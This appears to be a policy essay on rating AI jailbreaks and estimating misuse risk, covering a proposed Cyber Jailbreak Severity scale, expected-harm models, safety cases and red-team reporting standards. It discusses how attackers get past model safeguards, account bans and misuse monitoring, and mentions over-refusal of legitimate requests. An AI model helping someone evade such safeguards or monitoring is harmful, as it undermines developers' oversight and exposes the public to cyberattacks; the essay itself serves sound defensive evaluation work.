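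Anthropic is drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It outlined the idea when the controls ended and published a fuller draft a few days later. The scale covers only hacking and has five levels, from CJS-0 ("informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 ("critical"). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" means five, a CJS-4 jailbreak is 125 times as serious as a CJS-1.

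An evaluator scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores, and the total determines the level.

| Axis | What earns a high score | Effort it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Results well beyond the attacker's existing tools, useful even to experts | The part of completion that needs hacking expertise |
| Breadth | One technique that works on many targets and kinds of attack | None directly, but it spreads discovery effort over more attacks |
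| Ease of weaponization | A working attack with little effort or skill at prompting | Reuse, and some of completion |
| Discoverability | A technique that is public or very easy to find | Discovery |

High scores on the last two axes mean low effort, whereas points in the Common Criteria rise with effort.

If the capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy or widespread it is. Otherwise, the evaluator may raise the final level above the calculated one but never lower it. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include a single output that is dangerous enough by itself, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes worse when combined with others.

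Anthropic's own examples show how much a jailbreak's rating depends on the first axis. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes one at each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many hacking tasks gets CJS-4, while a harmless example of a database attack, taken from common tutorials, gets CJS-0, even though both could be equally quick to use.

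The severity level determines how fast a developer should respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity.

### Which effort the axes count

The CJS scale comes closer to separating the stages of an attacker's work than an attack success rate does. Discoverability covers how hard it is to obtain a technique, and ease of weaponization covers the work after the attacker has it. If someone publishes the hypothetical jailbreak that took an expert two weeks to find, its discoverability score rises but its ease of weaponization score stays the same.

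Completion effort is harder to find in the ratings. Anthropic counts the hacking expertise an attacker needs under capability gain and the prompting expertise under ease of weaponization. If a jailbroken model produces a mix of good and bad attacks that only an expert can tell apart, the jailbreak scores lower on capability gain. This is sensible, because the attacker still has to supply the judgement that the model was supposed to replace.

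But an attacker also needs targets, starting access and a way to avoid detection, and none of these has its own axis. Anthropic defines ease of weaponization as the human effort of turning a jailbreak into "a running attack", which could include all of them. Two evaluators scoring the same jailbreak on this axis might therefore measure different things. One might count ten minutes of prompting, and the other might count months of preparation like those before the Binance theft.

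Retries cause a similar problem. In Anthropic's first outline, a jailbreak that needs many retries scores low for ease, and one that works on the first or second try scores high. But the axis is supposed to measure human effort, and a script can make hundreds of attempts unattended. Getting past a filter that blocks 99% of attempts takes about 100 tries, which would be tedious by hand but trivial with software.

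### When the tools catch up

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging program that a huge number of other programs use. If someone had jailbroken a model to find the flaw when it became public in December 2021, and no other tool could find it, the jailbreak would have given attackers something new and received a higher level. Today, a jailbreak that produces the same output has a capability gain of 0 and is rated CJS-0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

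Log4Shell also received the maximum CVSS score, as CloudSEK's *What is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)?* (2026) notes. The two scoring systems don't conflict, because CVSS rates the flaw and CJS rates what the jailbreak adds. An unpatched server is still in danger, but attackers no longer need a jailbroken model to find its weakness.

The example also shows why evaluators need to be able to raise a level to make up for a low breadth score. A technique that works on only one vulnerability gets 0 for breadth, so a jailbreak that could find only Log4Shell would have gotten no breadth points even in 2021, when that one flaw exposed a large part of the internet.

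A moving baseline is right for measuring uplift, but it makes a CJS level valid only for the date of the assessment. Evaluators also have to decide which tools belong in the baseline. As FAR.AI points out in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others, so the least protected models matter most. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) report that the leading open-weight model gave a prohibited answer to 44% of 1,849 hacking prompts, while every closed frontier model stayed under 16% and the best two were under 1%.

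Those results suggest that attackers can already get answers to many of the questions that closed models refuse. They don't show that the open-weight answers are as good, and capability gain depends on the quality of the answers. An evaluator who checked only whether other models comply would set the baseline too high and underrate the jailbreak's severity.

Developers could also use the baseline to excuse weak safeguards. Suppose five companies release models with the same dangerous ability and equally weak safeguards. Each could rate a jailbreak of its own model 0 for capability gain because the other four models offer the same ability. All five ratings would follow the rules, yet attackers could use any of the five models. Attackers would lose the ability if all five companies fixed their safeguards, but a rating of 0 would give each company little reason to go first.

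### Adding up unlike scores

Adding points for different things was the weakest part of the Common Criteria method, and the CJS scale also adds them. It has a better excuse, because Anthropic describes the levels as roughly logarithmic. Suppose the danger of a jailbreak is the product of four factors: how much it adds to an attacker's abilities (*g*), how many tasks it works on (*b*), how easy it is to use (*e*) and how many attackers can get it (*d*). Then

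log(*g* × *b* × *e* × *d*) = log *g* + log *b* + log *e* + log *d*,

so adding the scores is the same as multiplying the factors. The rule for a capability gain of 0 also makes sense, since anything multiplied by zero is zero.

This works only if a point means the same thing on every axis. Suppose each point represents a threefold increase in danger. If publishing a technique raises the number of people who have it from one to 10,000, its discoverability score should rise by more than eight points. A jailbreak can get at most 4 points for capability gain. There may be fewer real attackers than that, but the number of people with access can clearly change by far more than a short scale can express.

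Jailbreaks with the same total can also pose very different problems. A secret technique that scores 3 for capability gain and 0 for discoverability gets the same total as a better-known one that scores 1 and 2, if they match on the other axes. The developer may have time to fix the first carefully, but a leak would be very damaging. The second is already within reach of more people but helps each of them less. Readers need to see the four scores to tell these cases apart, because both get the same level.

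Under the rule about zero, a one-point difference in capability gain can greatly change a jailbreak's rating. Anthropic's tests suggest a capability gain of 0 for the Amazon jailbreak, which would make it CJS-0. But an evaluator who thought Fable 5 had done the work slightly better than other models might give it 1, and then the other three axes would count. The technique was easy to use, the press had published it, and it might work on many kinds of flaw. If it got full marks on those three axes, its total would be only three points below the maximum.

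That total would probably overstate the danger, but nobody would be allowed to lower it. This ban is meant to keep ratings cautious, and it does stop a developer from lowering the level after adding up the scores. But it also gives an evaluator who expects the total to be too high a reason to enter lower scores, and that adjustment is harder for outsiders to see.

The scale wouldn't have settled the argument of June 2026 either. Anthropic would have scored the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 found, and the administration would probably have scored what a Mythos-level model might find next. They would have disagreed about the first axis, capability gain, instead of about the jailbreak as a whole. That would still have been some progress, because a test could resolve a disagreement about capability gain.

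### A score that jumps on publication

A technique's discoverability score can go from the minimum to the maximum in a day. A technique scores 0 if it takes months of specialist work to find or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. It gets the maximum score if it is public or so easy to find that it is effectively public.

The Amazon jailbreak fitted both descriptions at first. Researchers at a partner company had reported it privately, which suggests a score of 0, but it was simple enough for anyone to stumble on, which suggests full marks. Kahn's article settled the matter by quoting the prompt three days after the controls began, although the jailbreak itself hadn't changed.

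Secrecy is a poor reason to give an easy jailbreak a low score, since other people can find it independently. It is a better reason when the jailbreak took a specialist months to find, but even then the score depends on everyone involved keeping quiet. In both CVSS and the smartcard method, the main score stays the same when a weakness is published. An AI developer could do something similar by giving each jailbreak two scores, one for today and one for after a leak. A large gap would show which jailbreaks most need to be kept secret and which weaknesses to fix before anyone else finds them.

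### Who gives the rating

A company that rates jailbreaks of its own model has an interest in low scores. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that AI companies dispute the severity of outside testers' findings and grade them against criteria the testers can't see. Its authors say they had to personally contact people on the right teams to get attention for their findings. They think Anthropic is more open about hacking jailbreaks than about those for biological and other weapons because of outside pressure after the Fable 5 suspension, not because the risks differ.

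Publishing the CJS criteria partly answers the complaint that grading is hidden. The developer still has a conflict of interest, because it measures capability gain and can end the scoring at that step. Resilient Cyber compares this to software companies scoring flaws in their own products. But the developer often has the best evidence. Anthropic could compare Fable 5 with the less protected Mythos 5, which few outsiders could use.

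Governments could do the rating instead. While the controls were still in force, the think tank CNAS (2026) proposed that the US government collect reports of new jailbreaks centrally, assess their severity and respond accordingly. It also wanted CAISI and the National Security Agency to meet model developers every month to track the balance between attack and defence. This would give officials a better basis for decisions than a series of urgent phone calls. But governments can have interests of their own, and Axios describes the suspension as part of a long-running fight between the administration and Anthropic.

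So far, the industry has taken on this work. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 10 November 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style system that rates jailbreaks on capability gains, scope and how easy they are to deploy. These criteria closely match three of the four axes in Anthropic's earlier design, which suggests that the Forum kept much of it.

*The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) describes the Forum as an industry-supported body with six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Four of them were already working on Anthropic's draft. With Meta and OpenAI also involved, a shared scale is more likely to stop each company from inventing its own, but the companies still control the rules for rating their own products.

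Resilient Cyber would prefer a body with wider membership, such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance. OWASP is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System that covers many kinds of weakness besides jailbreaks. The author is a founding member of that project and admits bias, but the argument doesn't depend on OWASP being the right choice. The other founding members include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NIST and the National Security Agency, so moving the work there would not exclude the companies' expertise.

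### What two decades of CVSS suggest

People in software security have already tried using a severity score to decide which flaws to fix first. For years, US government agencies set their repair deadlines largely by one such score, CVSS. Resilient Cyber reports that the cybersecurity agency CISA has now replaced those rules with a decision method that gives more weight to circumstances. Resilient Cyber also cites research finding that choosing flaws by CVSS severity alone reduced risk no more than choosing them at random.

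The main reason is that attackers never use most of the flaws that look severe. A newer score, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Resilient Cyber says that organisations using it can cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work.

The CJS scale should predict real use somewhat better than a CVSS base score does, because it rates ease and discoverability, which both affect how many people will use a jailbreak. But those ratings are an evaluator's judgements about what attackers could do, while EPSS is trained on records of actual exploitation. The closest equivalent for jailbreaks would be a record of which techniques appear in real misuse, and most of that information is in AI companies' private account logs.

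A severity score also leaves out where people use the model. Resilient Cyber compares jailbreaking a customer service chatbot with jailbreaking a model that can operate a company's live systems without supervision. The same technique, with the same CJS level, might produce an embarrassing answer in the first case but shut down the business in the second. CVSS lets organisations adjust a base score for their own circumstances, but most never did, and Resilient Cyber expects that most won't adjust jailbreak scores either.

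Oathout and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that tests models, suggest a simpler addition. They score the seriousness of the request and the answer separately, then use both scores to judge the finding. This would identify a jailbreak that gets a model to agree to something terrible but produce nothing useful. They also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure, which no axis of the CJS scale records. By that standard, the filter that ended the Fable 5 suspension improved one result but worsened another.

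## How missing effort changes a risk estimate

A severity score ranks a jailbreak against other jailbreaks. A developer deciding whether to release a model, or a government deciding whether to restrict it, also needs to know how much harm people are likely to do with it. A simple way to estimate this is to multiply four quantities for each group of attackers and add up the results:

expected harm = sum over all groups of (*N* × *q* × *s* × *d*),

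where *N* is the number of attackers in the group, *q* is the chance that each one tries, *s* is the chance that someone who tries completes every step with the skill and budget they have, and *d* is the damage from a completed attack.

Hidden effort mainly distorts *s*, the chance that an attempt succeeds. Leaving out a difficult step makes *s* too high, and relying on testers who gave up early makes it too low. Hidden effort can also distort *q*, the chance that someone makes an attempt, because more people will try something they believe is easy.

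### Ten minutes or ten hours

Suppose 10,510 attackers want to misuse a model. Of these, 10,000 are casual attackers who will each spend one hour, 500 are persistent attackers who will each spend 20 hours, and 10 are organised groups that will each spend 2,000 hours. If a jailbreak takes 10 minutes, all 10,510 can get past the safeguards. If it takes 10 hours, only 510 can. If a report includes only the 10 minutes an expert spent typing and leaves out the rest of the 10 hours, an estimate based on it will overstate the number who can get through by a factor of about 20.

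The effect on harm depends on how much work comes afterwards. The table shows how many attackers finish.

| Work after the jailbreak | Jailbreak takes 10 minutes | Jailbreak takes 10 hours | Jailbreak leaks and takes 1 minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,510 | 510 | 10,510 |
| 15 hours | 510 | 10 | 510 |
| 1,000 hours | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Leaving out effort matters most at the step that stops most attackers. If the later work takes 15 hours, a persistent attacker has time for either that work or the 10-hour jailbreak, but not both. If the later work takes 1,000 hours, only the organised groups finish, whether the jailbreak took 10 minutes or 10 hours. Leaving out the 1,000 hours would then be a much worse mistake than getting the jailbreak time wrong, because an estimate that included only the 10-hour jailbreak would predict 510 completed attacks instead of 10.

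A leaked jailbreak also matters only if the difficulty of finding one was stopping people. If an attack takes no further work after the jailbreak, a leak raises the number of successful attackers from 510 to 10,510, possibly within a day. If it takes another 1,000 hours, the leak doesn't change the number unless the publicity attracts new attackers with large budgets.

The number of attackers who finish can still be a poor guide to harm. Suppose the attack takes no work after the jailbreak, and 1% of the casual attackers, 10% of the persistent ones and half of the organised groups actually try, making 100, 50 and 5 attempts. Raising the jailbreak time from 10 minutes to 10 hours cuts the number of attackers able to get through by 95%. If every attack does $10,000 of damage, total damage falls from $1.55 million to $550,000, a drop of 65%. If each organised group does $1 million of damage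 instead, the total falls from $6.5 million to $5.5 million, a drop of only 15%.

Many attackers can also succeed in much less than the average time. If successes come at a constant rate and take 10 hours on average, someone who searches for one hour has a 9.5% chance of finding a jailbreak. About 950 of the 10,000 casual attackers would then succeed, compared with about 430 persistent attackers, and any of them could post the jailbreak. In practice, most casual attackers would do worse, because published times such as AISI's come from specialists.

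### From red-team hours to a safety case

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses curves instead of sorting attackers into three groups with fixed budgets, which real attackers don't fit. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one is for an imaginary developer whose model would be dangerous without safeguards, and it covers novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. It counts only projects that last more than two weeks as attempts.

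The developer gives red-teamers a set of harmful requests and records how many they get answered as the hours pass. Experts separately estimate how a novice's chance of success grows with time, and how long novices are willing to keep going. The expected harm per year is

*R* = *a* × *D* × (average chance of success),

where *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the damage from each success. The average covers all the lengths of time that novices might spend. The developer calculates *R* with the guarded model and again with no model at all, and the difference is the risk the model adds. (The printed formula for the world without the model uses the success curve for an unguarded model, apparently by mistake.)

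The red-team results enter the calculation as a delay. A novice who makes *Q* requests a day to an unguarded model needs *r*/*Q* days to make *r* requests. If getting past the safeguards for all those requests takes an extra *E*(*r*) days, then

*p*(guarded, *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*(unguarded, *r*/*Q*),

where *p* is the chance of success after the given number of days. The novice reaches the same chance of success, but later, and some will have given up by then.

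A report needs to say whether the effort is needed once or for every request. Suppose a project needs 300 requests and takes 60 days at five requests a day. A universal jailbreak that takes 10 hours to find adds just over one eight-hour working day. A jailbreak that takes only half an hour but has to be found again for every request adds 150 hours, or nearly 19 days. If novices give up at a steady rate and last 30 days on average, the extra time reduces the number who finish by 4% in the first case and 46% in the second. The second safeguard stops more people, even though a headline could say that the model "can be broken in 30 minutes".

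In this method, experts choose the number of attempts, *a*, and it stays fixed regardless of red-team effort. The safety case therefore can't account for safeguards discouraging people from trying, or an easy jailbreak encouraging them.

Clymer and colleagues also simulate the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to rise above the acceptable limit, because novices still need time to finish their projects. A developer who can fix the safeguards or restrict the model within one month would act in time. But the simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt misuse, and they also say that a one-month response would be too slow for harms that take only a few days.

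Several of the paper's choices deliberately make safeguards look weaker than they probably are. The red-teamers are more skilled than novices and can answer the easiest requests first. This is sensible for a developer that wants to avoid underestimating risk, but the paper warns that too much caution could mean "crying wolf". It also calls the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. AISI, which worked on the paper, presents this approach as one option among several. A developer could instead argue that its model isn't capable enough to be dangerous, or it could help society withstand attacks.

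### Pricing each phase of an attack

The safety case treats everything after the jailbreak as a single curve, whereas Google DeepMind's approach to hacking separates the work into phases. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that the main danger is a sharp drop in the time, money or skill needed for phases that used to require a lot of it.

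"A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI" starts with more than 12,000 real cases in which people tried to use AI in cyberattacks, and uses them to choose seven typical kinds of attack. It identifies the bottlenecks in each kind from records of past breaches and experts' estimates of what each phase costs. It then selects tests that measure whether a model can do the work at those bottlenecks. The final step is meant to be a "cost differential score", which measures how much cheaper the model could make attacks.

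Suppose an attack takes 1,000 hours, with 50 for researching the target, 500 for finding a flaw, 300 for building an exploit and 150 for moving through the network unnoticed. A model that makes the research ten times as fast reduces the total to 955 hours. A model that makes finding the flaw ten times as fast reduces it to 550, which brings the attack within reach of someone with 600 hours. Building the exploit is then the longest phase, and further improvements in finding the flaw could save at most another 50 hours.

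Some companies' safety thresholds also refer to attackers' effort, but they don't all count the same work. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), the AI company Magic set its threshold at a "10x" reduction in the cost of attacks. Meta's framework refers to vulnerabilities that would take teams of human experts at least a month to find. In the 1,000-hour example, a model that found flaws instantly might cross Meta's threshold, but it would only halve the total work, far short of Magic's threshold. An early OpenAI framework suggested that a model could be high-risk if it made operators more than twice as productive at key hacking tasks, but OpenAI later dropped that measure.

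In Google DeepMind's framework, Rodriguez and colleagues recommend measuring time, reliability, required expertise and how easily an attacker can repeat the task, but their main published results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model, are success rates. The model solved 11 of 50 challenges overall and 6.25% of those that tested exploitation. These rates don't show how much effort each success takes, because more attempts might never solve the challenges the model failed.

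The bottlenecks also seem to have moved. In the 2025 tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash did much better at avoiding detection (40%) than at exploitation. In Irregular's 2026 tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded at every exploitation task but only about half of the evasion tasks. The tests differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a defender who relied on the 2025 results might now be focusing on the wrong phase of an attack.

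### A risk model with no safeguards in it

The risk-management organisation SaferAI has tried to estimate the harm itself. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. An attempt succeeds only if every step does, so the chance of success is also a product:

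*s* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ,

where each *p* is the chance of completing one step after completing the previous ones. Leaving out a step that 90% of attackers complete makes the estimate about 11% too high. Leaving out a step that 1% complete makes it 100 times too high.

One step the researchers left out is getting past the AI model's safeguards. They assume that attackers have full access to what the model can do, through either a jailbreak or a modified open-weight model. They justify this by pointing out that even the leading models were open to jailbreaks. They suggest that future estimates could multiply the result by the chance that an attacker gets access.

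Using a single multiplier for all attackers could make the estimate worse. In the example with 10,510 attackers, a jailbreak that takes 10 hours lets through 4.9% of them. If the attack needs another 1,000 hours of work, all the harm comes from the 10 organised groups, and all of them get through. Multiplying the harm by 4.9% would understate the risk by a factor of about 20. The estimate needs a separate probability of access for each type of attacker.

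Missing failures cause a different problem by hiding how much the number of successes could grow. Murray and colleagues note that attackers reveal little about their work, and mostly reveal their successes. Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts a year and succeed in 1% of them, but the records include all 100 successes and only 100 of the failures. An analyst would see 200 attempts with a 50% success rate, though the yearly total of 100 successes would still be correct. If AI then makes attempts ten times as likely to succeed, the true total rises to 1,000, but the analyst's model can't predict more than 200 because it includes only 200 attempts.

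The estimates of AI's effects are judgements, because nobody has data linking test scores to real attacks. The researchers approached 43 human experts, and nine of them estimated the effects for one ransomware scenario. Language models playing the part of experts estimated the effects for all nine scenarios. In the ransomware scenario, the models' probabilities were close to the humans', but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts also disagreed with each other much more about quantities than about probabilities. So even a perfect measurement of attacker effort would leave a lot of uncertainty about how many people are willing to make that effort.

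In seven of the nine models, harm was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI. Neither the weakest nor the strongest attackers consistently gained more from AI. The researchers call their results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

### Who does most of the harm

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in cybercrime damage. About 73% of this would come from the two least sophisticated tiers of attacker, through phishing, email fraud and common malware.

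If this is right, the effort of jailbreaking matters a great deal in hacking. Safeguards that stopped only those two tiers would prevent about $50 billion of damage and leave about $18 billion. The risk model also allows separate multipliers for different kinds of attack, which avoids applying one average to everyone. To bring the extra damage below $1 billion a year, restrictions would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what it would be if the AI model were open to the public.

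But the figures don't show that unskilled attackers cause most of the harm, because their large share is a modelling choice, as the authors acknowledge. They chose the inputs themselves and adjusted them to add up to $500 billion, an outside estimate of current cybercrime damage that could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They also leave out any help that AI gives to defenders, which they expect to matter most against the common attacks that unskilled attackers carry out.

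Anterola and colleagues reach a different conclusion about biology, arguing that even large improvements in finding information may not greatly raise the chance of a complete attack while the physical steps remain very unlikely to succeed. That is true of the absolute chance, but the relative change can still be large. If AI raised the share of attackers with a workable plan from 20% to 80%, and 1% of those could carry it out, the chance of finishing would quadruple from 0.2% to 0.8%. That would be a serious increase for an attack that could kill a great many people.

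The quadrupling depends on an assumption about who AI helps. In the example with 10,510 attackers, an easier first step made no difference to an attack with 1,000 hours of later work, because the groups that could do the later work could already pass the first step. Easier planning raises the risk only if it helps people who have the practical skills but were stuck on the planning, as a trained laboratory worker from a neighbouring field might be. To test this assumption, researchers would need to record which attackers fail at which step, as well as the overall pass rate for each step.

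Attackers may also have a choice of routes. If two independent routes each have a 10% chance of working and an attacker can try both, the chance that at least one works is 19%. Anterola and colleagues warn that an estimate based on only one route would make attacks look harder than they are. They also expect laboratory automation and biological design tools to weaken the physical barriers over time.

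They don't give a figure for biological risk because nobody has published suitable estimates for the individual steps. The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) described the evidence on biological risk as "limited and contested" and noted that AI's help varies between stages of weapons development.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the resulting choice an "evidence dilemma" because acting too early can lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. It reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests couldn't rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. The companies were responding to that possibility, not to a measured increase in completed attacks. The report doesn't recommend a particular policy.

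An expected-harm calculation gives some support to this caution. Suppose a novice's chance of completing an attack is equally likely to be one in 1,000 or one in 100,000. The average is about one in 2,000, roughly half the higher figure. A developer that assumed the lower figure until someone proved otherwise would underestimate the expected harm by a factor of about 50. The higher figure also needs evidence, because otherwise people could justify almost any precaution by inventing a high figure.

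### Would ten hours deter anyone?

Critics of safeguards argue that jailbreaking takes too little time to stop the people who matter most. Someone prepared to spend two years building a weapon has about 4,000 working hours, and a 10-hour jailbreak adds 0.25% to that. In the example with 1,000 hours of later work, the jailbreak would stop an organised group only if it took more than 1,000 hours.

The time a jailbreak takes is better compared with the time the model would save than with the total length of the project, because the attacker could also do without the model. The forum post *A call for a quantitative report card for AI bioterrorism* argues that capability is better thought of as a cost than as something people either have or lack. If the model would save a group 500 hours, a 10-hour jailbreak still leaves a saving of 490 hours, but if it would save only six, the group has no reason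 to attempt the jailbreak.

Defenders of safeguards reply that many would-be attackers are impulsive. Someone who is angry for an evening may give up after a few refusals, and the casual attackers in the example can't spend 10 hours. The safety case accounts for this by using a range of times that novices are willing to spend. Impulsiveness is a good reason to protect a model against harms that need little further work, such as threats or simple scams. It is a weaker reason when the harm takes years, since impulsive people would rarely finish even without safeguards. Some might become more committed after an encouraging early answer, but the safety case assumes that the model affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt needs.

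Account bans can add to the 10 hours. In the safety case, the main red team keeps its accounts, but the developer tells members whenever they would have been banned and adds time to their totals. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account. If a ban follows every two hours of searching and each new account takes five hours to get, an attacker who succeeds at the tenth hour of searching has been banned four times and spent 30 hours in total. That would stop the persistent attackers who have 20 hours available, but hardly anyone who has two years. The delay would be shorter where resellers offer cheap accounts, as FAR.AI's Adam Gleave says they do.

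A ban may deter attackers more by showing that they have been noticed than by adding work. Clymer and colleagues include human review and reports to the police among the safeguards. A group willing to spend another 20 hours might abandon the model if each attempt could lead to an investigation. Estimates in hours or dollars leave out this risk, so a jailbreak that took 10 hours in a test without monitoring may be much less useful in practice.

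The strongest reply is that an attacker on a long project has to get past the safeguards repeatedly without being noticed. At an independent 1% risk of detection per request, only about 5% of attackers would make 300 requests undetected, compared with about 74% at a 0.1% risk. The developer may also keep fixing the weakness. If it blocked the jailbreak every two weeks and the attacker needed 10 hours to find a new one each time, keeping access for two years would take about 520 hours, more than the 500 hours saved by using the model.

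A good jailbreak may hide every request from the monitoring system, so the chances of detecting each one aren't really independent. An attacker could also ask all 300 questions on the first day, before the developer has fixed anything. The example safety case assumes that a novice benefits from no more than three answers a day, which is reasonable if each question depends on the result of the last experiment. But an experienced group might know most of its questions in advance. It could also use an open-weight model on its own computers, without bans or monitoring, if that model were good enough for the work.

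How much safeguards deter committed attackers therefore depends mainly on how often companies detect those attackers and how useful unmonitored alternatives are. There is little public evidence about detection. Anterola and colleagues say a proper audit would need figures on how often people get past identity checks, jailbreak the model or take over other people's accounts. They found that such figures are scattered across many sources and that some may not be public.

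## What a paper or threat assessment should report

Some of the effort missing from risk estimates should be easy to report, because testers usually know roughly how long a test took and what they used. Several organisations have published guidance on what to disclose, but each set of guidance covers only part of an attacker's effort.

### What existing guidance asks for

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), gives the most detailed guidance. It is a standard for reporting how models perform on sets of chemistry and biology questions. It has 28 criteria, and a developer can earn full, half or no credit for each. Twenty-three outside experts commented on drafts.

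Two of the criteria deal directly with effort. For the first, developers have to say whether testers tried to get past the model's safeguards and, for full credit, how hard they tried, for example in hours. For the second, they have to describe how they elicited the model's best performance, including the prompts and tools they used and, for full credit, the limits on time or tokens.

In McCaslin and colleagues' sample text for an imaginary model, a red team spends 240 hours over six weeks developing 89 techniques for getting around safeguards, then another 12 hours on one test that the model often refused. This is much more useful than "we tried to jailbreak the model", but readers still can't tell how many of the 89 techniques worked, how long the first success took or how quickly someone else could reuse it. The sample text also says that six full-time researchers spend eight weeks on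 elicitation, which is about 1,900 hours. The criterion doesn't require staff hours, so a real developer could leave them out and still get full credit.

The standard also doesn't cover red-team exercises or uplift trials, the source of many claims about effort. McCaslin and colleagues offer only preliminary advice on uplift trials, such as to report how much training participants had in using AI and whether the model's safeguards were on.

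The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) carries more legal weight. Developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) who sign it must send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models. The report must explain how they ran and scored their evaluations, how they elicited the model's abilities, and what access and other resources the evaluators had, and it must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The elicitation must match what likely attackers could do, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

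Signing the Code is voluntary, but regulators presume that companies following it comply with the EU's AI Act, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. The Commission was due to start enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Evaluators may not use all the resources they are given. A developer could truthfully report giving a team three weeks and unlimited queries whether the team broke the model on the first morning or never broke it.

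The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers first state what their safeguards must prevent, preferably naming the attackers they have in mind and any assumptions. This makes figures for attacker effort easier to interpret, because a delay that stops casual attackers may not stop organised groups. The detailed questions are in a separate template, not in AISI's summary.

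The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) mostly describes what the Forum's member companies do, and its section on testing doesn't list what to publish. It mentions the effort needed to get past safeguards as one possible input to estimates of the remaining risk. It also reports that many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect attackers to have, for example by raising query limits. This is a sensible precaution, but it can make a jailbreak faster to find. A reader who learns that a jailbreak took five hours, but not that the testers had extra access, may assume that an outsider would also need five hours.

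*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, recommends standard reporting of how easily people can bypass safeguards and how well the model performs once they have. It also recommends separate results for each major way a company offers a model, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms.

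### What developers' reports leave out

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM criteria. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one report. No report met the other seven, which included a full description of elicitation. No test in the Gemini report met more than five of its 19 applicable criteria, even partly. The highest count for any test in the Claude report was 11 of 23.

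A report can hide real progress if it doesn't explain how the test format affects scores. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of virology troubleshooting, using a version in which each question has a single correct choice. When the test's designers ran both models on a harder version, where a model has to identify every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI did state which format it had used, and the designers hadn't yet published their recommendation, but few readers would have guessed how much the format mattered.

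All three reports came out before STREAM, so the companies could not have followed it. Reed and colleagues had helped write STREAM, and some of their grades relied on judgement, although they invited the companies to object. They chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time, so other developers probably disclosed less. They had the impression that reporting was improving, and reports on newer models may do better.

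### Eight things to report

The table below lists what readers need to interpret a claim about effort. Most of the items appear in the guidance above. The comparison without AI follows Vaccaro and colleagues' case for measuring uplift. STREAM doesn't require authors to separate discovery from reuse. It covers the remaining work only through a general request to note major differences from real-world conditions.

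The right-hand column applies the list to a claim by Cunningham and colleagues that red-teamers found one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 queries to the production version of Anthropic's classifiers.

| What to report | Anthropic's production classifiers |
|---|---|
| Who attacked, and with what skill | Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme; skill levels blank |
| Hours, including failures | About 1,736 |
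| Attempts and computing power | 198,000 queries; computing power blank |
| Tools and access | Access through Anthropic's programming interface, eight target questions, and practice questions with marking guides |
| Discovery and reuse, separately | 30 hours to find the one high-risk jailbreak; reuse blank |
| What the output was checked for | An AI grader's score of at least half that of an unguarded model |
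| Comparison without AI | Blank |
| Work left to do | Blank |

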